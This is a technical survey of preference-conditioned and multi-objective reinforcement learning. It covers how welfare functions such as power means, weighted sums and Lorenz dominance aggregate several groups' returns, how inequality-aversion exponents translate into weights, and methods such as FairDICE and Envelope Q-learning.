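# Preference-conditioned policies that let deployers choose the welfare trade-off after training

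## What is left open when one policy serves several groups

A system that serves several groups has to trade their interests against one another, and ordinary training fixes that trade-off before anyone uses the system. A preference-conditioned policy is a learned decision rule that takes as an input how much each objective or affected group should count, so whoever deploys it can change its behaviour without retraining it. Researchers developed the idea in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, and later applied it to language models.

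*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes a public health programme whose staff have a limited budget and must decide, step by step, which enrolled people to contact. One reward function favours older people and another favours people on low incomes, so they lead to different schedules. Whoever fixes the reward function before training has largely decided who gets contacted.

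### Returns, and the ways of adding them up

A policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward is a number assigned to the outcome, and a policy's return is the total reward it yields on average. When each group has its own reward function, a policy has one return per group, and these form its return vector (J_1, J_2, ...). Two return vectors often have no natural order, since one may be higher for group 1 and the other for group 2. Somebody therefore has to supply a rule that turns each vector into a single number.

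The simplest rule is a weighted sum, w_1·J_1 + … + w_n·J_n, in which the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Another is the power mean with exponent p, defined for positive returns:

W_p = ((J_1^p + … + J_n^p) / n)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1.

At p = 1 this is the plain mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum, the return of the worst-off group. Lowering p raises inequality aversion, meaning how much more a gain to a worse-off group counts than the same gain to a better-off one. (An exponent below 1 works rather like weights that lean towards whichever group is behind.)

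Suppose a developer can choose among three policies for two groups:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Minimum (p → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **6.0** | 4.47 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | **5.29** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | **5** |

A is best by the mean, B by the geometric mean and C by the minimum. More generally, A is best for every p above about 0.62, B for p between about −1.5 and 0.62, and C for lower values. With the same data and algorithm, group 2 therefore gets a return of 2 if the engineer sets p = 1 in the training objective, and 4 if the engineer sets p = 0. Kim and colleagues point out that small changes in p can sometimes produce dramatically different policies, but that much of the existing work takes one value of p as given.

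All three policies lie on the Pareto front, the set of achievable return vectors in which no group can gain without another losing. A policy with returns (6, 4) would not, because B gives group 1 more and group 2 just as much. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weighted sum of the groups' returns, and it is usually smaller than the front. A, B and C form one. If w is the weight on group 1, C is best when w is below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 0.4, and A above 0.4. A fourth policy D with returns (8, 3) would also be on the front, because none of the other three is at least as good for both groups. But no choice of w makes D the best, so a convex coverage set can leave it out.

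Leaving D out loses nothing if the policy may randomise. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are then enough to build the whole front. Running A two times in five and B the other three gives average returns of (8.2, 3.2), better than D for both groups.

A welfare function applied to average returns can hide unequal outcomes. A fair coin toss between returns of (10, 2) and (2, 10) for two groups has an average of (6, 6), which looks equal, but every toss leaves one group with 2. Applying the function to averages suits a policy that runs many times over the same groups. Where people live with a single outcome, as patients do with a course of treatment, Hayes and colleagues recommend applying the function to each outcome and then averaging the results.

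### How training fixes the choice

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers usually learn the reward from people, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a system of three parts: collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise the policy against that model without letting it drift too far from where it started. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model r then learns to predict their picks, normally under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of preferring answer y_1 to answer y_2 is σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Xiong and Singh (2025), in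 *Projection Optimization*, write the last stage as a search for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far from its starting point can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike. With several reward models, the usual practice is to replace r with their weighted sum and leave the rest of the objective unchanged.

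Ordinary RLHF pools everybody's labels into one reward model. If the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, the resulting policy follows an implicit aggregation rule and not society's preferences. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show with a tiny example how much the pooling can destroy. Half the population values three alternatives X, Y and Z at 1, ½ and 0; the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled, the comparisons come out even on every pair, and no single reward model can recognise Y as the compromise. Keep the two halves apart, and both the geometric mean and the minimum select Y. (The plain mean is still no help, since every alternative averages ½.)

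Zhong and colleagues propose multi-party RLHF, in which a party may be one person or a stakeholder group and every comparison is labeled with its party. The method first fits a reward function for each party and puts a confidence set around each estimate. It estimates the rewards jointly through a shared low-dimensional representation, so each party's data help estimate the others' rewards. Then, for a chosen welfare function, it scores each candidate policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the confidence sets and returns the policy with the highest score. This guards against choosing policies that look good only because there is little data about them. They prove that the welfare gap between the returned policy and the best one shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons per party, provided the comparisons cover what the best policy would do.

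Training produces one policy for one welfare function. Zhong and colleagues treat the welfare function as an explicit design choice and call their equal weighting of the parties a normative choice. But a deployer with a different view of fairness cannot change the welfare function in the finished model. Xiong and Singh make the practical objection that the method requires retraining the whole policy whenever the aggregation changes.

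### Postponing the choice

The first of those two steps does not depend on the welfare function, so the same estimated rewards can be used for the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. Postponing the choice of welfare function therefore affects only the second step. The developer now has to deliver a policy for every permitted setting, meaning the weights or exponent that someone supplies when using the system. In the example above, the finished system should behave like A at p = 1, like B at p = 0 and like C when p is very low.

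An adjustable policy can fail in a way that a fixed policy cannot. A deployer may ask for setting B and get competent behaviour that is close to what setting A should produce. Faithfulness here means how closely the policy's returns at a setting match those of the best policy for that setting.

The motive predates language models. Hayes and colleagues describe an "unknown utility function scenario", in which the developer cannot know at training time how users will value the objectives and so computes a set of policies to choose from later. They use a reservoir to illustrate a closely related case, where people choose directly among the finished policies. Farmers want water stored for the irrigation season, people on the shore want the lake kept from flooding, and a local council could choose after seeing what each policy delivers. More commonly, an engineer combines everything into one reward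 and adjusts it until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer must then guess both what the real decision makers want and how changing the reward will change the behaviour. (Doubling the reward for power output need not double the power.) They add that a system built around one fixed reward has to be retrained when people change their minds.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, applied this argument to large pre-trained models. They wrote that deciding the trade-off before training shifts responsibility to the engineers and reduces transparency, while choosing afterwards allows better-informed trade-offs. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, introduced the term "steerable pluralism", which is still used. A model has steerable pluralism with respect to a set of attributes if, given a query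 and one of the attributes, its response faithfully reflects that attribute.

The name covers much more than welfare trade-offs, because an attribute can be a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalisation to one user, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the name to organisations that want a model to adopt their own decision policy. Adopting the outlook of one user or organisation does not involve weighing their interests against anyone else's.

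### Weighting qualities and weighting people

Most of the language-model work assigns weights to qualities of an answer. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) let users trade helpfulness against harmlessness, or mathematical correctness against compliance with formatting instructions. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the weights into the prompt as a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". These weights let a deployer choose how the model answers, but they don't show how the choice affects each group of users. To find out whether lowering the harmlessness weight from 80% to 60% is good for nurses and bad for teenagers, someone would have to measure separately how each group fares.

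The same formulas can combine qualities or people, so the two uses are easy to confuse. Taking a power mean of helpfulness and harmlessness and sending p to minus infinity produces a model with no glaring weakness in either quality. That may be sound engineering, but it doesn't protect the worst-off people. Sorensen and colleagues separate the two uses in their proposed benchmarks. One type tests whether a model can shift between arbitrary objectives, and another models the members of a "jury" individually and combines their utilities through a welfare function with an inequality-aversion parameter. Xiong and Singh include both uses in one scheme, where all groups share the same reward for each quality, each group has its own weights over the qualities, and a further rule combines the groups. An 80/20 split of those weights describes one group's tastes, and the question of who gains at whose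 expense arises only when the groups are combined.

A setting is thus a welfare setting only if each reward measures how well some group fares and the rewards are on comparable scales. The second condition is the harder one. If all of group 2's returns are tripled, as a change of unit might do, the three policies become A (10, 6), B (7, 12) and C (5, 15). C then has the highest mean instead of A, and B has the highest minimum instead of C. A change of unit doesn't affect which policy has the highest geometric mean, but moving the zero point can. If 10 is added to every original return, A becomes (20, 12) and its geometric mean is 15.49, just above B's 15.43, although B was ahead before the change.

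Reward models learned from comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the unit of a group's reward scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so any constant added to a group's rewards cancels out. The unit depends on how consistently the group's labellers choose. Near-unanimous choices produce large fitted differences and erratic choices produce small ones, regardless of how much is at stake for the group. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant by assumption and acknowledge that a different constant may select a different policy. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the values people report may not share a scale, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists comparing utilities between people among the field's contested assumptions.

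Standardising rewards, a common technical fix, makes matters worse when the rewards stand for groups of people. Karouzos and Aletras standardise each reward across a batch of sampled answers, subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that no quality dominates merely because its scores have a larger range. This is sensible for qualities whose units have no meaning. With groups, it would give one that is barely affected by the choice of answer as much influence as one that is greatly affected.

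Research on balancing qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness is still useful here, because the method for making a model respond to a vector of weights is the same whatever the rewards stand for. Findings about whether models follow their weights can therefore apply to groups, but a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't show anything about welfare.

The most direct way to offer a choice of settings is to train and store a separate model for each one. Lee and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for language models, and three families of methods try to avoid it. A preference-conditioned policy is a single policy, trained across many settings, that takes the requested one as an input, either in its prompt or through its parameters. A second family trains one specialist model per objective and blends the models' parameters or predictions in the requested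 proportions. Rewarded soups, for example, blend parameters. The third approach is to store a few finished policies and deploy whichever suits the setting. Kim and colleagues build such a portfolio so that, for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in it reaches a guaranteed fraction of the best achievable welfare.

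## Choosing between weights and an inequality-aversion exponent

The designer of an adjustable policy has to decide whether deployers set a list of weights, one per group, or a single exponent p for the power mean. Weights are tied to named groups, so a deployer who sets them to (0.33, 0.67) makes a unit of return to group 2 count twice as much as a unit to group 1, however well group 2 is already doing. An exponent applies equally to all groups and gives priority to those with lower returns.

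Weights are easier to train on, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it. A power mean with p below 1 is not a weighted sum, and the algorithms that train on it directly are more specialised. But an exponent is easier to use, because it is a single number. With ten groups, a deployer would have to choose nine independent weights, and few people could say what a weight of 0.07 for the fourth group commits them to. Often the designer can get both advantages by training the model on weights and translating each exponent into the weights that produce the same policy.

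### From an exponent to weights

The translation works when the set of achievable return vectors is convex (any weighted average of two achievable vectors is also achievable). This holds if policies can randomise and only expected returns matter. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a single model that chooses probabilistically between two answers, provided each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features.

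Let J* be the achievable vector with the highest power mean W_p, and let J be any other achievable vector. A small step from J* towards J stays inside the set, and it cannot raise W_p, because J* is already the best. For a small enough step the change in W_p is proportional to the sum over groups of (∂W_p/∂J_i)·(J_i − J*_i), so that sum is never positive. J* therefore maximises the weighted sum whose weights are the partial derivatives, which are

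∂W_p/∂J_i = (1/n) · W_p^(1−p) · J_i^(p−1).

Everything before the last factor is the same for all groups and cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one:

w_i = J_i^(p−1) / (J_1^(p−1) + … + J_n^(p−1)), evaluated at J*.

The weights are equal at p = 1 and inversely proportional to each group's return at p = 0. Xiong and Singh use a power mean that also has a fixed coefficient s_i for each group or objective, which makes w_i proportional to s_i·J_i^(p−1). A designer could use s_i to represent the number of people in each group and use p to set the inequality aversion.

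Suppose the front for two groups is the part of the ellipse (J_1/10)² + (J_2/5)² = 1 where both returns are positive. Group 1 can get at most 10 and group 2 at most 5.

| Exponent p | Return to group 1 | Return to group 2 | Weight on group 1 | Weight on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 6.22 | 3.92 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| −∞ | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

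(In the last row the formula breaks down, and the weights come from the slope of the ellipse at the point where the returns are equal.)

These weights depend on what is achievable. Suppose the most that group 2 can get falls from 5 to 2.5. The weights (0.33, 0.67) used to produce the p = 0 policy, but they now give returns of (8.94, 1.12), which are the returns p = 2/3 would give. To stay at p = 0, the deployer needs weights of (0.20, 0.80), which give (7.07, 1.77). Fixed weights can therefore come to correspond to a weaker aversion to inequality. An exponent keeps its meaning, but someone has to translate it into weights again.

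### A lookup table for exponents

In practice nobody has the front as a formula. Given a model that accepts weights as an input, the designer can find the translation by measurement:

1. Choose a grid of weights, such as every multiple of 0.1 for two groups.
2. Run the model at each grid point on held-out cases, which played no part in training, and record each group's average return.
3. For every exponent on offer, compute the power mean of each recorded return vector and store the weights with the highest.
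4. When a deployer requests an exponent, look up its weights and give them to the model.

Only the runs take much compute, and their number doesn't depend on how many exponents the system offers. The table also corrects some of the model's errors. If the model behaves at 0.3 as it should at 0.4, this shows up in the measured returns, and the table stores the weights that work.

On the ellipse, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 does well at p = 0. A weight of 0.3 on group 1 gives returns of (6.51, 3.80) and a geometric mean of 4.97, against a best possible 5.00. But the same weight is also the best on the grid for p = −1, so a deployer who moves from p = 0 to p = −1 would see no change and might conclude that the control is broken.

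Grids also grow quickly with the number of groups, since steps of 0.1 make 11 points for two groups, 66 for three and 8,008 for seven. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, so the designer should measure the stored weights again on fresh cases.

With many groups, it may take less computation to use the formula as a search rule: start with equal weights, measure the returns, reset each weight in proportion to J_i^(p−1), and repeat. The steps need damping, because at p = 0 on the ellipse full steps alternate forever between (0.50, 0.50) and (0.20, 0.80), while a single half-size step on a logarithmic scale reaches (0.33, 0.67). Xiong and Singh also turn the power mean into a series of weighted-sum problems. They fix a target c and consider the set of return vectors whose power mean is at least c. Their algorithm finds the direction from the current average returns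 to that set and uses it to weight the next problem. They prove that the method converges, but someone has to supply c or find it by trial.

### Ties and gaps

The best policy for an exponent is always among the best for the implied weights, but other policies may be equally good for those weights. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, worth (1, 4) and (3, 1) to two objectives. The highest geometric mean comes from taking the (1, 4) action with probability 0.58, for expected returns of (1.83, 2.75). The implied weights are (0.6, 0.4), and with those weights both actions score exactly 2.2, so every mixture of them does too. That includes always taking (1, 4), which has a geometric mean of 2.00 instead of 2.25. A finer grid of weights doesn't help, because the model should always take (1, 4) if the first weight is slightly below 0.6 and always take (3,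 1) if it is slightly above.

Ties like this occur wherever the front has a straight stretch. In the setting Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, the achievable set is a polytope, and almost every weighting selects one of its corners. For a model that handles thousands of prompts, the set may have so many corners that the gaps between them hardly matter, but they will matter for a system with only a few possible actions.

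One remedy is to store two weightings and the probability of using each. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) mentions a simple way to mix policies, which is to run one for one episode and another for the next.

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy also removes the ties. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that, with a strictly convex penalty, the welfare problem and the weighted-sum problem with the implied weights have the same single solution. In their example, the reference data contain the (1, 4) action 70% of the time, and the solution to both problems takes it with probability 0.66. Language-model training normally includes such a penalty. But the proof uses the raw derivatives as weights, so a designer who rescales them to add up to one also has to divide the penalty strength β by their original sum. With two groups, logarithmic utilities and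 returns near 100, the raw weights add up to about 0.02, so β would have to be fifty times larger.

Weights have a worse problem when policies cannot randomise. Suppose there are three policies, worth (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) to groups 1 and 2. With weight w on group 1 and 1 − w on group 2, the two unequal policies score 1 + 9w and 10 − 9w. At least one of these is always 5.5 or more, while (5, 5) always scores 5. No sweep over weights will therefore select (5, 5), although it has the highest power mean of the three for every p below about 0.78.

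### Average returns or single outcomes

If the system can toss a fair coin to choose between (10, 1) and (1, 10), the expected returns are (5.5, 5.5), which is better for both groups than (5, 5), but every toss leaves one group with 1. Whether the toss is an improvement depends on whether the welfare function is applied to the returns of each run or to the expected returns. Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a name for each option. G denotes the vector of total rewards from one run.

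- **Scalarised expected returns (SER)** is W(E[G]): average the returns first and then apply the welfare function.
- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR)** is E[W(G)]: apply the welfare function to each run and then average.

At p = 0, the toss is worth 5.5 under SER and 3.16 under ESR, while the (5, 5) policy is worth 5 under both. SER and ESR always agree for weighted sums. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an early example where they disagree, using the product of two returns as the welfare function. Under SER, a policy that averages 1.5 per step on each objective beats one that averages 1 on each. Under ESR it loses, because the product of its two returns is zero in every run.

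SER suits repeated use over the same groups, and ESR suits outcomes that each person experiences once. But both cases can apply to the same group, which may encounter the system thousands of times while each member encounters it once.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third possibility, applying the function to the rewards at each time step and then summing the results. They describe three employees who share tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose on one day does harm, and so can the total over a month or the average over years. Each calls for a non-linear function at a different timescale, and they argue that a responsible employer should consider them all at once, which existing methods do not do. For a deployer, "p = 0" is therefore incomplete until the designer states the period over which returns accumulate.

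The link between exponents and weights holds for SER, but under ESR the best policy can be (5, 5), which no weights select. ESR also makes sequential training harder. Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear function of a total does not split into a part for the past and a part for the future, and many algorithms rely on that split through the Bellman equation. The policy therefore has to know what each group has already received. A one-step problem, such as writing a single answer to a prompt, has no past to track, so a developer can apply ESR by taking the power mean of each answer's reward scores and training on the result as an ordinary reward. Xiong and Singh begin with that form and then apply the power mean to average rewards, which is SER. The setting p = 0 could therefore refer to different objectives in two language models.

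The coin toss also bears on whether a designer should offer an exponent at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted sums with an aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If social preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. SER breaks the first condition, because it rates the toss above both of its possible results. ESR breaks the second. It rates a certain (5.5, 5.5) above the toss, although each group expects the same from either. Some people will think that a fair chance is worth something in itself, and others that unequal results are bad however they came about, but anyone who applies an exponent to utilities has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions. (If the returns measure something else, such as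 income, a concave function of them may simply be a conversion into utility.)

### Positive rewards, a meaningful zero and common units

Power means with low exponents need positive returns. At p = 0 the mean depends on the logarithm of each return, which is undefined for negative returns, and a return just above zero makes the implied weight J_i^(p−1) very large. Kim, Moondra and colleagues, who build portfolios of policies for all p up to 1, assume that every reward lies between two positive bounds. Training reward models on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's scale.

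Adding a constant to one group's reward doesn't change which policy a weighted sum selects, because every policy's score shifts by the same amount. With an exponent, the same change can alter the chosen policy considerably. If we add 5 to group 2's reward in the ellipse example, the group looks better off even though nothing has changed for anyone in it.

| Exponent p | Returns chosen before | Returns chosen after, without the added 5 |
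|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8.94, 2.24) | (8.94, 2.24) |
| 0 | (7.07, 3.54) | (8.66, 2.50) |
| −∞ | (4.47, 4.47) | (8.00, 3.00) |

At p = 0, an arbitrary constant reduces group 2's return by 29%. The observed behaviour would have been optimal at about p = 0.88 on the original scale, so a deployer who requested Nash welfare (p = 0) has received something close to the plain mean (p = 1).

The exponent's effect also depends on the units. Doubling the numbers on group 2's scale turns the ellipse into a circle, and every exponent then selects the same policy, worth (7.07, 3.54) in the original units. Rescaling rewards, a common technical step, could cause this by accident. Kim, Lee and colleagues follow a benchmark that rescales each objective's reward to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the data. Applied to two groups of people, this amounts to judging that the best recorded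 outcome for one group is as good as the best for the other.

Developers have found ways to make the mathematics work, but each assumes something about welfare. Xiong and Singh choose a baseline policy and fix the constants so that every reward has the same average under it. If the rewards stand for groups, this amounts to assuming that all groups are equally well off at the baseline. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that a plain average lets many slightly good scores hide a dangerously low one, and transforms each reward around a threshold τ, the minimum that a developer wants any answer to reach. The threshold gives the scale a reference point, but someone has to choose it. An exponent is easier to justify for measured outcomes with a natural zero, such as appointments kept or litres of water delivered, though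 even these may be worth more to one group than to another.

### Learning the implied weights during training

FairDICE avoids the sweep by finding the weights while it trains the policy. It is an offline method, so it learns only from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. It maximises the sum of u(J_i) over the objectives, minus β times a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, where u is the alpha-fair utility, x^(1−α)/(1−α), or log x at α = 1. Without the penalty, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the power mean with p = 1 − α.

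The algorithm represents a policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Expected returns are linear in those frequencies, so the problem is concave and any local maximum is also a global one. Kim, Lee and colleagues then introduce a separate variable k_i for each return J_i, constrained to equal it. Each constraint has a multiplier μ_i, and at the optimum μ_i = u′(J_i) = J_i^(−α), which is the implied weight before scaling. Training adjusts these multipliers together with an estimate of the value of each situation. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more emphasis on those that serve the weighted objectives. The method needs only one extra number per objective, but it requires a separate training run for each α.

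In a small grid world with three goals, one per objective, the method learned from 300 random trajectories. With α = 1, it visited the goals almost equally often and had a total return of 0.082, compared with 0.086 for the version that maximised the plain sum. Jain's index, a measure of equality that reaches 1 when all returns are equal, was 0.996 with α = 1 and 0.500 with the plain sum. When Kim, Lee and colleagues perturbed the learned weights in other small problems, Nash welfare fell, as the theory predicts.

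The results on simulated robots have not held up. *[Re] FairDICE* (Adema, Galliamov and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate the work and found a mismatch of array shapes in the public code. The mismatch gave every recorded action the same emphasis, so the robot policies had only imitated the data, and the learned weights had no influence on them. β had no influence either, which explains why performance had seemed so insensitive to it. The original team confirmed the error. After Adema and colleagues corrected the code, most values of β gave worse results than plain imitation, and they found no rule for choosing a good one. With β tuned, the method clearly beat imitation on one dataset and roughly matched it on most others, but tuning requires trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

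Adema and colleagues confirmed the main results in small discrete problems, including the effect of α. They also tried an environment with 100 individuals in five groups, where the method came close to a fair policy after learning from random behaviour but not after learning from biased behaviour. So the weight formula is sound, but learning the weights from records of unequal treatment is much harder than the formula implies. They also found that FairDICE tolerates occasional negative rewards as long as each expected return is positive, because it applies the logarithm only to expected returns. An ESR method would need every outcome to be positive.

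### Ranks and Lorenz curves

The generalized Gini function expresses inequality aversion through weights that belong to ranks. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by sorting the returns from lowest to highest and taking the weighted sum

w_1·J_(1) + … + w_n·J_(n), with w_1 > w_2 > … > w_n > 0,

where J_(1) is the lowest return. It equals the smallest weighted sum that anyone could get by handing out the same weights to the groups in a different order. On the ellipse, a weight of 0.67 on the lower return selects (7.07, 3.54), the same policy as p = 0. A weight of 0.80 makes the returns equal, and raising it further changes nothing.

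Adding the same constant to every group's return leaves the choice unchanged, so negative returns cause no difficulty. This is an advantage over the power mean when the shared zero is arbitrary. The function still depends on which group is worse off, so the groups' scales must be comparable, and adding a constant to only one group's return can change the result. With many groups, the deployer also has many weights to choose, although each now applies to a rank instead of a particular group.

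Siddique and colleagues state that the convex coverage set always contains a best policy for this function, but that is true only if the set includes randomised mixtures. Among the three deterministic policies above, a weight of 0.7 on the lower return gives (5, 5) a score of 5 and the other two 3.7, yet the convex coverage set leaves (5, 5) out. Siddique and colleagues also prove that randomising can raise the score, and they show why the policy may need to remember past rewards. Suppose two groups have so far received (10, 0), the weights are 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher, and the system can next deliver (0, 10) or (5, 5). If the policy considers only future rewards, it prefers (5, 5), which scores 5, to (0, 10), which scores 2. If it also counts past rewards, it prefers (0, 10), which brings the totals to (10, 10) and scores 10, while (5, 5) scores 7.

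Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) leave more of the choice to the deployer in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. The Lorenz vector of a set of returns lists the lowest return, the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the total. One return vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. For example, (5, 3) dominates (8, 0) because their Lorenz vectors are (3, 8) and (0, 8). Moving some return from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, always produces a dominating vector.

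λ-Lorenz dominance makes the test adjustable by comparing policies on λ times their sorted returns plus (1 − λ) times their Lorenz vector, for λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted returns, so (4, 2) still eliminates (1, 3), but (5, 3) no longer eliminates (8, 0). Raising λ can only add policies to the surviving set, which always stays within the Pareto front.

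On the ellipse with λ = 0, the surviving policies run from (8.94, 2.24) to (4.47, 4.47), the same range that exponents from 1 to minus infinity cover. The unequal end moves out to (9.70, 1.21) at λ = 0.5 and to (10, 0) at λ = 1, while the equal end stays where it is. So λ limits how unequal the options can be, but it doesn't select a single policy as p does. Michailidis and colleagues tested the approach on transport network planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where a planner would still have to pick one of the surviving networks.

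## Training one reinforcement-learning policy for every weighting

A lookup table that turns exponents into weights is useful only if some policy behaves well at every weighting in it. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) used Envelope Q-learning to train a single network to do this.

Envelope Q-learning extends Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Envelope Q-learning adds the weights w as an input and makes Q(s, a, w) a vector, with one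 expected return per group.

### The training loop

1. At the start of each episode, draw weights w at random.
2. At each step, feed the state and w to the network, which outputs a return vector for every action. Take the action with the highest weighted sum w·Q(s, a, w), or occasionally a random one, to keep exploring.
3. Store the state, the action, the vector of rewards and the next state, but not the weights.
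4. Draw a batch of stored records and a separate batch of new weights, and compute a training target for every pairing of the two.
5. Adjust the network towards those targets, then carry on acting.

Step 4 trains the network on old experience using weights that were not in use when the experience was recorded. This works because the weights affect which action the system takes but not what the action leads to. If a health programme phoned an older patient while older people had a weight of 0.9, the record of what happened is just as informative for a weight of 0.3. A batch of 32 weightings gets 32 training examples from each record. The system has to store rewards as vectors, though, because a sum can't be reweighted later.

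### One update by hand

The training target for weights w is

y = r + γ·Q(s′, a*, w*),

where a* and w* are the action and the weighting that maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′). So the method searches over actions, and also over the estimates that the network makes for other weightings.

Suppose the system has just received a reward of (1, 0) and can now go left or right, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The batch contains two weightings, and it is early in training, so the network's estimates are still poorly matched to their weights.

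| Action in s′ | Weights given to the network | Estimated returns | Score at (0.75, 0.25) | Score at (0.25, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.75, 0.25) | (4, 3) | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Right | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 8) | 2.75 | **6.25** |
| Left | (0.25, 0.75) | (8, 1) | **6.25** | 2.75 |
| Right | (0.25, 0.75) | (3, 4) | 3.25 | 3.75 |

For weights (0.75, 0.25), the third row is best, so the target is (1, 0) + 0.9·(8, 1) = (8.2, 0.9). For (0.25, 0.75), the second row is best, and the target is (1, 0) + 0.9·(1, 8) = (1.9, 7.2). A method that maximises over actions alone can use only the estimates made for the weighting it is updating, so its targets would be (4.6, 2.7) and (3.7, 3.6). It would have to learn each good route again under the right weights.

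Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to the best weighted sum at every weighting. The proof treats two return vectors with the same weighted sum as equal, so it doesn't settle the ties discussed earlier. In practice the method can't search over every weighting, so it takes the maximum over the sampled batch.

The network is also hard to fit because the best policy can jump abruptly from one behaviour to another as the weights change, which makes the error surface rough. Yang and colleagues therefore start by penalising errors in the whole return vector and gradually shift to penalising errors in the weighted sum.

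Envelope Q-learning was tested on four tasks. One was a binary tree whose 64 leaves hold fruits with different amounts of six nutrients, where each fruit is the best choice for some weighting. Coverage was measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of found solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions found. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987, against 0.914 for the version that maximises over actions alone. Its weighted sum fell short of the best possible by 0.6% on average, against 1.6% for the other version. In a restaurant-booking dialogue, the success rate increased with the weight on success. In the video game Super Mario, with five objectives, the average weighted score was 321, against 163 for the other version, although the spread between runs was large.

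The same network can also help someone who can score outcomes but can't say how to weight the objectives. The system searches for the weights that produce the highest-scoring behaviour. In tests on five Mario variants that each rewarded a single objective, 100 episodes of search gave that objective the most weight in three of the five.

### When past rewards matter

Envelope Q-learning doesn't need to track past rewards because it maximizes a weighted sum, which splits into one term for past rewards and another for future rewards. A power mean with p below 1 doesn't split this way.

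Suppose that on the last step of a run the policy can give either 3 to group 1 or 1 to group 2. If the totals so far are (9, 1), the choice is between (12, 1) and (9, 2), with geometric means of 3.46 and 4.24, so group 2 should get the reward. If the totals are (1, 9), the choice is between (4, 9) and (1, 10), with geometric means of 6.00 and 3.16, so group 1 should get it. The state and the options are the same, so no single entry Q(s, a) can be right for both cases.

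The usual remedy is to add the accrued rewards to the state. The welfare function then applies once to the final totals, and the recursion works again. But this multiplies the number of states. If a system has 100 states, and each of five groups can have accrued any whole number from 0 to 20, the enlarged system has about 408 million states. With discounting, the state also has to include the number of steps that have passed.

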